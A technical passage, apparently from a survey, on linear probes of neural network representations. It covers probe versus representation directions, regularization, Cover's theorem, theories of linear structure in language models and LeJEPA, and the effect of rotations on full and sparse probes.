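If the representation is linear and the columns of A are linearly independent, a probe can read every concept exactly. Independence means that no representation direction is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as concepts. The matrix AᵀA then has an inverse, and one can form the pseudoinverse

A⁺ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

Multiplying the hidden state by it gives

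A⁺h = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀAz = z.

The rows of A⁺ are the probe directions. They work however many concepts are active, and the representation directions don't need to be orthogonal.

Researchers don't know A in practice, but if the data are noise-free and the concepts vary independently, unpenalized least squares finds probe directions that work as well as those computed from A. The argument also covers any yes/no concept defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of the values in z. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) illustrates that a flat boundary between concept values stays flat in the hidden states when those states have as many dimensions as there are concepts.

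If the columns are dependent, some change in the concept values leaves the hidden state unchanged, so no probe can detect it. A linear probe can still read concept i exactly as long as aᵢ is not a weighted sum of the other directions. When there are more concepts than dimensions, a linear probe can still read them approximately if few are active at once, but Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions required grows roughly with the square of the number active.

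### Why probe directions differ from representation directions

Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with the concepts "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on it, suppose the representation directions are

a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8).

Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The cat probe must give 1 on a_cat and 0 on a_happy, and the happy probe must do the reverse. The only solutions are

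b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25).

The table compares the cat probe with a reading taken along the cat representation direction.

| Text | Hidden state | Reading along a_cat | Reading along b_cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, about a cat | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Happy, about a cat | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |
| Unhappy, about a cat | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Happy, no cat | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
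| Unhappy, no cat | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | 0 |

Along a_cat, a happy text without a cat scores higher than an unhappy text about one. The probe direction, about 37 degrees away, removes this error because it is at right angles to a_happy, so making a text happier moves its hidden state parallel to the probe's boundary. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes the same geometry as a shear. If two concept directions start out perpendicular, tilting the second also tilts the boundary for the first concept but leaves the first concept's direction unchanged.

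Changing a concept without affecting others therefore requires a different direction from the one used to read it. Adding a_cat to a hidden state raises the cat value by 1 and does not change happiness. Adding b_cat, the reading direction, raises the cat value by about 1.56 and lowers happiness by about 0.94.

Probes that classify statements about equally well can differ in how much their directions change a model's answers. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to language models' hidden states for false statements about Spanish vocabulary, and measured how far the models' answers moved towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident as it was about true statements. With probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 in a 13-billion-parameter model and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13,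 although both probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

Lee and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Park and co-authors that links measuring a concept to changing it. The result uses a different inner product, under which unrelated concepts are perpendicular. The proof covers only the last layer of a language model.

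The two directions can differ far more than in the cat example. Garg and colleagues take a set of nearly perpendicular unit vectors, one vector cᵢ for each concept and two spare ones, p and q, and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq.

The shared parts barely affect the readings because p and q are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ. With λ = 3, the cosine similarity is only about 0.1 between each concept's representation and probe directions, but about 0.9 between the representation directions of any two concepts. Two concepts can therefore have nearly the same representation direction and still be read separately.

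The vectors in this construction are more than three times as long as the cᵢ, and Garg and colleagues prove that some extra length is unavoidable. If no representation or probe vector may be longer than 1 and the readings must be nearly exact, each concept's representation and probe directions nearly coincide, and different concepts are nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues add that the distinction between the two directions explains a common confusion about which weights in a sparse autoencoder give a concept's "true" direction. The weights that detect a concept contain probe directions and the weights that write it back contain representation directions, so neither set is the "true" one.

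### Noise and the penalty

Long probe vectors amplify noise in the hidden states. If each coordinate contains independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the reading from a probe vector b has standard deviation σ‖b‖. For two concepts whose unit representation directions have cosine similarity c, the probe that reads one and exactly cancels the other has length 1/√(1 − c²).

If σ = 0.1 and the cut-off is halfway between the readings for "no cat" (0) and "cat" (1), then with c = 0.6 the probe's length ‖b‖ is 1.25, and normally distributed noise causes an error on about 3 texts in 100,000. With c = 0.99, the length is 7.1 and the error rate is 24%. Without noise, the probe would read the concept exactly in both cases. The error rate rises because the gap between the groups, which is 1/‖b‖ wide, shrinks from 0.8 to 0.14.

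A concept also needs enough variance to survive the regularization penalty. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyze ridge regression along the principal components of the hidden states, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated. In the notation of the ridge formula given earlier, the weight on each component is

(covariance with the label) / (variance + λ).

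The penalty therefore multiplies the unpenalized weight by variance/(variance + λ), which is close to 1 for high-variance components and close to 0 for low-variance ones. In the brightness example, the two principal components have variances of about 8.53 and 0.47, and the smaller one carries most of the information about dogs. At λ = 20, the probe keeps 30% of the weight on the large component but only 2% on the small one, so it fails because it can no longer cancel brightness. At λ = 0.01, it keeps 98% on the small one.

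Removing the penalty creates the opposite problem. In any finite sample, a component unrelated to the concept still correlates with it slightly by chance, and if the component's variance is tiny, dividing by it produces a large weight. Emneby and colleagues calculate that the typical size of such a weight is the label's standard deviation divided by σ√n, where σ is now the component's standard deviation. With 8,000 examples, a label of standard deviation 1 and σ = 0.01, that is about 1.1. A penalty of λ = 0.01 would reduce the weight to about 0.01, but it would suppress a real concept stored in that component just as strongly.

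### How extra dimensions make separation easier

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counts exactly how many labellings of a training set a linear probe can fit. Take N points in d dimensions, none of them in a special alignment. Of the 2ᴺ ways to label them yes or no, the number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ].

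Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out a short proof. Add one new point to N existing ones. If some boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new point, a slight shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings are of the first kind, and

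C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

Repeating this step gives the formula. A probe with a constant b can have a boundary that doesn't pass through the origin, which counts as one more dimension. For four points in the plane, such a probe can therefore produce C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two it cannot produce are exclusive-or and its opposite.

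LeWM's hidden states have 192 coordinates, so a linear probe on them has 193 adjustable numbers. If the hidden states are in general position, the probe can separate every possible labelling of up to 193 frames. It can separate exactly half of the labellings of 386 frames, and fewer than one in a million of the labellings of 500 frames. If an encoder had 1,024 coordinates, a probe could still separate every labelling of those 500 frames. A perfect training score on 500 frames would therefore be strong evidence against random labels for LeWM, but no evidence for the 1,024-coordinate encoder.

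Cover also asked how many examples it takes to settle the label of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training labels put it on one side and some on the other. For random labels and many dimensions, his formula implies that almost every new point is ambiguous until there are about twice as many examples as dimensions. With ten times as many examples as dimensions, about one in nine new points is still ambiguous. Real concepts usually need fewer examples, because examples with the same label tend to cluster, which Cover's calculation leaves out.

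Language-model probes often have too few labels by this standard. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its labelled hidden states are often nearly separable, yet its tuned logistic probes reached only 74–79% test accuracy on a hate-speech dataset, even at the best layer of each of six models. The paper also compares the test accuracy of probes trained on samples of different sizes with a theoretical prediction that depends on the number of examples per dimension. The median correlation was 0.90 across 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. More labels might therefore raise a probe's low accuracy without any change to the encoder.

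A probe that has merely fitted random labels will do poorly on test data, but a probe can do well on test data because of extra dimensions that the encoder never learned to use. For example, adding the product h₁h₂ as a third coordinate makes exclusive-or linearly separable for new examples as well as old ones, since h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ is 1 for every "yes" and 0 for every "no". A wide untrained network computes many nonlinear combinations of its inputs, and some weighted sum of them may approximate this product.

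## Why do some encoders lay concepts out linearly and others not?

Most encoders are not explicitly trained to make concepts readable by a weighted sum, so any linear structure has to come from the training objective, the architecture or the data. This structure is easy to explain in image classifiers, because they are trained on labelled classes and their last layer is linear. Language models and self-supervised image encoders are trained without labels for concepts such as "happy" or "dog", yet they often represent these concepts linearly. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and a probe is most likely to fail where their assumptions do not hold.

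### Next-token prediction

A language model's output layer holds a vector g(y) for every possible next token y. To predict the token that follows a text x, the model takes the dot product of its final hidden state f(x) with each g(y) and turns the results into probabilities with softmax. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows how this step can produce linear concept directions.

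One mathematical model of text uses a list of yes/no concepts. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open, and the next token reveals them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open until "king" or "queen" follows. If g(x) is the vector for token x, gender is linear in this model when g(king) − g(queen) points the same way as g(man) − g(woman) and the difference for every other pair of tokens that differ only in gender.

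One of their arguments uses log-odds. Dividing two softmax probabilities cancels the shared denominator, so

log [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

If these log-odds are the same for every such pair in any given context that leaves gender open, then all the difference vectors have the same dot product with that context's f(x). They can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those f(x). The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but many concepts are correlated in real text.

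Their other argument doesn't depend on matching log-odds. Some contexts rule out one value of a concept. After "Her Majesty the", the probability of "King" should be almost zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so the loss keeps falling as the vectors for "King" and "Queen" move apart. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, therefore keeps pushing them apart. The difference vector of each such pair acts as a linear classifier that separates female contexts from male ones, and on such problems gradient descent converges to the direction with the widest gap between the two groups. Every pair is trained on the same contexts, so all the difference vectors converge to the same direction, and their cosine similarity approaches 1 as training continues indefinitely.

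A further result matters more for probes because it concerns the context vectors f(x), which probes read, rather than g(y). If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the differences between context vectors align with the same direction. These theorems cover a simplified part of the training problem, with one concept at a time.

Jiang and colleagues tested this by training small models on randomly generated systems of three to seven concepts, with as many dimensions as concepts. Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, for both tokens and contexts. The random systems generally violate the log-odds condition, so this result mainly supports the gradient-descent argument. In the language model LLaMA-2, difference vectors between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned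 better with related token differences than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that the next token reveals every concept. They assume that the model has learned the true next-token probabilities, that its token vectors are varied enough to span the space, and that a text and its next token together almost determine the concepts. With some further conditions on how the concept probabilities vary between tokens, the final hidden state is approximately

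f(x) ≈ A · ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values given the text, and A and b are fixed. This is a linear representation of the log-probabilities, but it doesn't make all of them linearly accessible. Twenty yes/no concepts have more than a million combinations, and a hidden state with a few thousand coordinates cannot hold a million independent numbers.

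Lee and colleagues point out that Jiang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the last layer, whereas sentiment probes do best in the middle layers and worse towards the end. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied texts on six scientific topics in 11 language models and found that, unlike sentiment, the topics became more separable in deeper layers.

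### Linear readouts inside the network

The architecture could also explain why concepts are laid out linearly in the middle layers. In a transformer, the architecture most language models use, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, applies a fixed matrix to one token's vector and adds the result to another's. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that any concept the network reads through such linear steps must occupy the same subspace in every context.

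Suppose a fixed weighted sum w·h of the hidden state h gives the concept's value in every context. Two contexts with the same value then have the same w·h, so their hidden states can differ only at right angles to w. The readout therefore depends only on the hidden state's component in a subspace that is the same for every context.

This argument assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because the theorem applies only to concepts that a fixed weighted sum can already decode. Information can pass through a linear step without being linearly decodable. For example, if a matrix copies the two coordinates of the exclusive-or example from one token to another, the information about exclusive-or survives, but no weighted sum can decode it before or after the copy. There is pressure towards linear encoding only where the network must use a concept in a single linear step, as at the output layer.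 Saurez and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem may not cover concepts used through nonlinear gating, such as the products of hidden states that determine how much one token draws on another.

Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, and replaced its linear output layer with a small neural network. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%, where chance is about 1%. With some other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear output layer therefore allows a nonlinear code but doesn't force one. However, the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from Jiang and colleagues', whose proofs also assume a linear output layer.

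Saurez and colleagues also tested whether a concept has the same direction in different contexts. They took the hidden state for a word such as "France" and used it, without training, to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The best attention head in an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model classified 83% of phrases correctly among five countries, but only 52% among six emotions. In the much smaller GPT-2, the best heads scored 38% on countries and 17% on emotions, which is no better than chance. These scores are for the best heads only, and a typical head would score lower.

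### Joint-embedding prediction

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related views, such as two nearby frames of a video. Training pushes the encoder to give both views similar hidden states, which it could do trivially by giving every input the same vector. LeJEPA, a recent version, prevents this with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the hidden states of the whole dataset towards a standard normal distribution, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.

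In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove that this recipe can recover the variables that generated the data. They suppose that N latent variables z, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, produce each image through an unknown nonlinear process. (These are facts about the world, unlike the encoder's latent state.) Write h(z) for the hidden state the encoder computes from that image. The latent variables are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second view comes from

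z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The encoder has N outputs and can undo the process that generates the images. If its hidden states follow the standard normal distribution exactly, the average squared distance between views is smallest if and only if

h(z) = Qz

for some orthogonal matrix Q. The hidden state is then a rotated or reflected copy of the latent variables, and a full linear probe can undo the rotation. *DSReg* (2026) points out that each coordinate may still mix several latent variables, and aims to recover them individually.

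Why can't a nonlinear encoder do as well? Each coordinate of the hidden state has fixed variance, so bringing the two views closer is the same as making them more correlated. A latent variable has correlation ρ between views. Its square does worse, because the average of z′² − 1 for a given z is ρ²(z² − 1), which makes the correlation only ρ². More generally, any function of normal variables with finite variance splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, built from the Hermite polynomials. The degree-d part has correlation ρᵈ between views, and parts of different degrees don't correlate across views. If a coordinate has a fraction w_d of its variance at degree d, its correlation between views is

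w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

and it equals ρ only if w₁ = 1. With ρ = 0.9, a coordinate that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic reaches 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. The best encoder is therefore linear in z, and the coordinates must be uncorrelated with variance 1, which makes Q orthogonal.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Consider worlds whose latent variables are independent, change by additive noise and have the same distribution p in both views. Among these, only normally distributed latent variables guarantee a linear result. The best encoder uses the function φ of a latent variable that is most correlated between views. In continuous time, with noise of constant strength K, this function satisfies

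Kφ″ + K(log p)′φ′ = −λφ

for some positive constant λ. If φ is linear, φ″ is zero and φ′ is constant, so (log p)′ must be a straight line. That makes log p a downward parabola, which is the normal distribution. For other distributions, the best φ still rises or falls throughout, but it is curved.

A curved φ harms some probes more than others. The paper's analysis suggests that if all latent variables share the same distribution and change in the same way, the hidden state is a rotation of φ(z₁), …, φ(z_N), but the paper leaves a rigorous treatment to future work. A linear probe could then not recover the exact value of z₁, but if φ is increasing, it could still detect whether z₁ exceeds a cut-off t, because this happens exactly when φ(z₁) exceeds φ(t).

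Real training only comes close to the optimum. Let δ be the excess of the distance between views over the best value for the hidden states' variance, and let ε be the distance of their covariance matrix from the identity. Then for some orthogonal Q,

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

The nonlinear part of the hidden state is at most D, which is 2δ when ρ = 0.5 but about 50δ when ρ = 0.99, because nonlinear distortions are penalized very little when the views are almost identical. The proof checker Lean has verified all these theorems, assuming standard background results.

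### Experiments with LeJEPA

Klindt and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data with 2 to 4,096 latent variables. They scrambled the variables with a nonlinear network and trained an encoder with a matching architecture, so it could unscramble them. Linear regression on the scrambled data recovered the latent variables with an R² of 0.73 to 0.78. On the trained encoder's hidden states, R² was above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables it dropped to 0.66, because SIGReg estimates the distribution from one training batch at a time, and batches of 256 examples were too small. With batches of 1,024, R² was again above 0.999. So a linear probe can do badly when training batches are too small, even if the data and the objective satisfy the theory.

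They also varied the shape of the latent distribution, from heavy-tailed through normal to nearly uniform. Recovery was best for normal variables with LeJEPA and two other objectives. For heavy-tailed variables, recovery stayed high with LeJEPA but collapsed with VICReg, which constrains only variances and covariances.

A more realistic test used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints and an encoder with two outputs. When the joint angles followed the normal model above, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9. The researchers then trained encoders on recordings of the arm under a trained controller, with pairs of frames at various intervals:

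| Frames between views | R² for the shoulder | R² for the wrist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The arm, the images and the objective were the same in both conditions, so how the arm moved in the training data determined whether a probe could read the wrist. The short intervals did badly partly because the two views were almost identical, with correlations of 0.999 or more at an interval of one frame. The drop can't be attributed to non-normal variables alone, because the recordings break several assumptions at once. The angles are not normally distributed, the joints change at different speeds, and the shoulder can turn past a full circle. The test images also showed normally distributed angles, unlike those in the recordings.

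Nobody knows the latent variables of natural photographs, so Klindt and colleagues probed for factors that people had labelled, such as an object's pose or the background. They compared three encoders with the same architecture and training images. Over the nine factors with enough data, mean balanced accuracy was 0.677 for LeJEPA, 0.628 for iBOT and 0.589 for DINO. An untrained network scored 0.545, and chance was 0.5. All probes used 64 dimensions, which may have put DINO and iBOT at a disadvantage because reducing their vectors to that size discarded a larger share of each vector. Small neural-network probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than linear ones on each encoder, so nonlinear encoding probably wasn't the main reason for the low scores.

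### Which concepts and encoders should resist a probe?

The LeJEPA theorem implies that a linear probe will fail on some concepts even if training succeeds perfectly. A perfect encoder makes the latent variables linearly decodable, but people's concepts may be nonlinear functions of those variables. For example, suppose the concept is how far a joint is bent, regardless of direction, measured by z². For a normal variable, z and z² are uncorrelated, so if h(z) = Qz, the best linear probe for z² has an R² of zero.

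Concepts that change quickly between views may also not be linearly decodable. If a slow latent variable has a correlation of 0.99 between views and a fast one has 0.95, the square of the slow variable has a correlation of about 0.98, which is higher than the fast variable's. An encoder with only two outputs can then do better by using the second for the slow variable's square and dropping the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in their experiments.

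An encoder with too few outputs also loses latent variables. With eight latent variables, R² was 0.49 for an encoder with four outputs and 0.24 for one with two, close to the ratio of outputs to variables. Each encoder kept some directions intact and dropped the rest, so a more flexible probe couldn't have recovered them.

In supervised training, it matters how concepts combine in the inputs and in the training targets. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied a linear network trained on objects that vary in shape and colour. They measured α, the cosine similarity between the shape direction among red objects and the shape direction among blue ones. Let ν be the strength of the exclusive-or of shape and colour divided by the strength of shape alone, measured once in the inputs and once in the targets. Under symmetry assumptions about the data, and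 with the output layer always at its optimum, α ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_inputs · ν_targets)) / (1 + √(ν_inputs · ν_targets)).

If both ratios are 1/4, α is 0.6. If the targets label shape and colour separately, ν_targets is zero and α is 1. A concept should therefore lack a consistent direction if its effect on both inputs and targets depends on another concept. In a deep network trained on pictures of 3D shapes, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. Yang and colleagues also prove that common nonlinear functions reduce this alignment, and report evidence for this in DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. A probe may therefore do better on values taken just before a nonlinear function than just after it.

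There is some evidence that rare relations are harder to decode from language models with linear probes. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and co-authors, who found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Frequency is not a variable in the theorems about next-token prediction, but they assume training has run to completion, which is less plausible for facts that rarely appear in the training data.

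The evidence is mixed on whether a nonlinear stage between the hidden state and the training loss makes an encoder harder to probe. In the division experiment, such a stage often came with a nonlinear code. But when Klindt and colleagues added a small neural network to LeJEPA to predict one view's hidden state from the other's, R² stayed at 0.988. They note that such a predictor could in principle absorb a nonlinear distortion, so a high R² is not guaranteed. The question also matters for masked-image encoders, which learn through a nonlinear decoder.

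None of these theorems covers an encoder used on data unlike its training data. This may help explain why a linear probe did worse on DINO-WM than on LeWM in TwoRoom. LeWM was trained on that environment with SIGReg, whereas DINO-WM uses a general-purpose encoder whose training did not specifically favour a linear code for the position of a red dot.

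## Does rotating a representation make a linear probe fail?

A rotation cannot make a full linear probe fail. Refitting the probe rotates its weights in the same way as the hidden states, so every input gets the same score as before. Rotation causes problems for methods that depend on the coordinate axes, such as sparse probes, and for probes that researchers reuse on another model without refitting.

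### The proof for a full linear probe

A rotation replaces each hidden state h with Qh, where QᵀQ = I. If we also replace the weights w with Qw and keep the constant b, the score is

(Qw)·(Qh) + b = wᵀQᵀQh + b = w·h + b.

This shows that a probe with identical outputs exists, but not that training would find it. Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that training does find it for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The loss depends on the weights only through the scores, which stay the same, and the penalty, which also stays the same because ‖Qw‖² = wᵀQᵀQw = ‖w‖². Every w therefore has the same loss on the original data as Qw has on the rotated data. With a positive penalty, the loss has a single minimum, so if training on the original data gives ŵ, training on the rotated data gives Qŵ. The new probe's predictions on rotated test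 examples are the same as the old probe's predictions on the original ones.

The same argument applies to ridge regression, discriminant analysis and the difference of means, which rotates with the data because Qμ₊ − Qμ₋ = Q(μ₊ − μ₋). Cross-validation selects the same penalty after rotation, because every candidate probe keeps the same held-out scores. Early stopping makes no difference either. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradient descent from zero weights follows a rotated copy of its original path, so it stops at a rotated copy of the original weights.

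Standardization breaks the symmetry because it rescales each coordinate separately. In the earlier example with pictures of varying brightness, a ridge probe with λ = 20 classified only half of the validation pictures correctly. Standardizing the two coordinates wouldn't help, because their variances are already similar (4 and 5). But if we first rotate the hidden states to their principal components, which have variances of 8.53 and 0.47, and then standardize, the same penalty shrinks both weights by the same factor, and the probe classifies all four validation pictures correctly. In other data, rotating before standardizing could just as well make a probe less accurate.

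### Other invertible linear maps

Suppose an invertible matrix M, which may stretch and shear as well as rotate, turns h into Mh. The weights M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose, give the old scores:

(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mh) = wᵀM⁻¹Mh = w·h.

Adding a shift doesn't change this, so a linearly readable concept stays linearly readable under any invertible affine map, which is an invertible linear map with or without a shift.

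A regularized probe can still fail after stretching, because the penalty suppresses directions with little variance. Suppose a concept sits on a coordinate that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. If M divides that coordinate by 100, ridge regression with λ = 0.01 keeps 1% of the unpenalized weight instead of 99%. When a full probe fails, a low-variance direction or a badly chosen penalty is a more plausible cause than a rotation.

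Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that because the coordinates of a hidden state are partly arbitrary, researchers should prefer families of probes that remain the same set under every invertible affine map. They prove that if such a family consists of continuous functions, has finitely many adjustable numbers, and contains all sums and multiples of its members, it must be the set of all polynomials up to some degree (or the zero function alone). Linear probes are the case of degree 1. Limiting the number of nonzero terms breaks this stability, so a concept can look accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another. In their tests, full quadratic probes converted to new coordinates reproduced the old scores to machine precision, but probes with few terms did not.

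### A concept spread over 100 coordinates

Suppose a hidden state has 100 uncorrelated, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, and the concept's value is simply h₁. One coordinate then reads the concept perfectly. After a random rotation, coordinate j becomes

h′ⱼ = Qⱼ₁h₁ + Qⱼ₂h₂ + … + Qⱼ,₁₀₀h₁₀₀,

and its correlation with the concept is Qⱼ₁. The 100 numbers Q₁₁ to Q₁₀₀,₁ form one column of an orthogonal matrix, so their squares add up to 1. The average square is 0.01, which makes 0.1 a typical size for the correlation. Even the best of the 100 coordinates usually has a correlation below 0.3. A full linear probe that uses this column as its weights still recovers h₁ exactly.

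Sparse probes fall between these extremes. The rotated coordinates are still uncorrelated, so the best R² of a probe limited to certain coordinates is the sum of their squared correlations with h₁. The table shows approximate scores for a probe that uses the best k coordinates and has unlimited training data. Accuracy is how often the probe correctly predicts whether h₁ is positive.

| Coordinates allowed | R² before rotation | R² after rotation | Accuracy after rotation |
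|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 59% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.44 | 73% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.65 | 80% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.93 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Only the concept's position relative to the axes has changed, so an accuracy of 73% does not mean that the encoder represents the concept weakly.

An L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, has a similar problem. The rotation raises this sum from 1, for the weights (1, 0, …, 0), to about 8, although the sum of squares is still 1. If the loss is half the mean squared error, L1 regression on these coordinates moves each weight towards zero by λ and sets any weight smaller than λ to zero. With λ = 0.1, R² is 0.99 before the rotation and about 0.48 after it. With λ = 0.3, R² is 0.91 before and almost zero after, because usually no rotated coordinate has a correlation above 0.3 with the concept. With plentiful labels,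 validation will select a penalty close to zero, and the L1 probe will decode the rotated concept as well as any other linear probe.

A rotation can also help a sparse probe. In the five-picture example, an eighth of a turn moved "dog" from two coordinates onto one. A sparse probe depends on the concept's direction lying close to a few axes, and there is often no reason to expect that it will. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which uses sparse probes to look for individual units in language models, argues that concepts should be directions because networks mostly add vectors, scale them and project them onto directions. None of these operations favours the coordinate axes.

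The network's nonlinear functions give the original axes a special role. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its inputs generally changes what the network computes. Between two linear steps, the next matrix can be adjusted to cancel any rotation. A sparse probe on values just after a nonlinear function therefore tests whether a few of the network's own units carry the concept. If the probe fails, the concept may still be present. Researchers who want sparse readings without relying on the original axes can first look for better directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

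### Why rotation matters when labels are few

Given enough labels, a linear probe on all dimensions finds the concept whatever its direction. A method that favours the axes can need far fewer labels if the concept lies along one, but rotating the representation removes this advantage.

Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant learning method, there is a task with d coordinates in which the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds a cut-off, yet the method needs a number of examples proportional to at least d/ε to get its error rate reliably below ε, for any ε below 1/8. With an L1 penalty, logistic regression needs a number of examples that grows logarithmically with d, provided that a few coordinates suffice, and at most polynomially with the number of relevant coordinates and the precision required. Going from 100 coordinates to 10,000 multiplies d by 100 but only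 doubles log d.

*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains why a rotationally invariant method cannot learn faster when the concept lies on an axis. Such a method has the same loss on every rotated version of a task, so it would have to learn equally fast when the concept lies in any other direction. There are too many directions to distinguish with only a few labels.

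*A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) gives an extreme example. The inputs have d independent normal coordinates, and the label equals one of them. A learner designed for this setup can identify that coordinate from a single example by finding the one that matches the label. A rotationally invariant learner with k examples has an expected loss of at least (1 − k/d)², compared with a loss of 1 for always guessing zero. In 100 dimensions, the bound is 0.81 after 10 examples and 0.25 after 50.

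Ng's experiments show the same gap with noisy labels. He trained logistic regression on 100 examples with up to 1,000 normally distributed coordinates, only one of which was relevant, and used 30 of the examples to choose the penalty strength. With an L2 penalty, the error quickly approached 50% as the number of irrelevant coordinates grew, but with an L1 penalty it stayed low even with 1,000 coordinates. Randomly rotating these inputs first would have left the L2 results unchanged and removed the L1 probe's advantage.

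Some gap remains even when there are more labels than dimensions. Ghosh and colleagues study normally distributed inputs with random yes/no labels whose probabilities depend on s of the d coordinates. They measure excess risk, which is how far a probe's average logistic loss exceeds the lowest possible value. With n examples, any rotationally invariant method has an excess risk of at least a constant times (d − 1)/n, while methods that exploit sparsity can reach roughly s log(d)/n. This gap comes from the randomness in the labels. If the labels were the true probabilities, an ordinary probe could recover the weights exactly once n exceeded d.

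Ghosh and colleagues get close to the faster rate by writing each weight as a product, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and running gradient descent on u and v. Each weight then changes at a speed proportional to its own size. Weights on relevant coordinates grow quickly, while the others stay near zero if training stops in time. Their error bound also contains terms that don't vanish as n grows, so the s log(d)/n rate describes only part of it.

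A full L2 probe needs exactly as many labels after a rotation as before it, so these results do not make a rotated encoder harder for it. The results also concern unfavourable cases. Ng points out that support vector machines, which are rotationally invariant linear classifiers in their basic form, can work well in very high dimensions if the gap between the classes is large relative to the spread of the data. A probe may therefore need few labels if the encoder gives the concept a lot of variance. If the concept has little variance and lies across many axes, a low score from a few hundred labels is poor evidence that the concept is missing.

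### Undoing the rotation without labels

If a rotation stops sparse probes from finding concepts, another rotation could let them find those concepts again. *DSReg* is a method for finding such a rotation without labelled examples. It starts from LeJEPA's ideal hidden state, h = Qz, which is a rotated or reflected copy of the latent variables z. Statistics of the hidden states can't determine Q, because a standard normal distribution is unchanged by any rotation or reflection.

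DSReg also uses the images. Each latent variable affects a set of pixels, which the paper calls its footprint. Suppose an object's position z₁ affects pixels 1 and 2, and its colour z₂ affects pixel 3. A table of which variable affects which pixel then has three nonzero entries. If we mix the variables into (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, each mixture affects all three pixels, so the table has six nonzero entries. We can recognize the original variables because their table has the fewest nonzero entries.

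Formally, DSReg looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes the number of nonzero entries in the derivative ∂x/∂(Rh), where x is the image. An entry counts as zero only if it is zero for practically every input. The theorem makes three assumptions:
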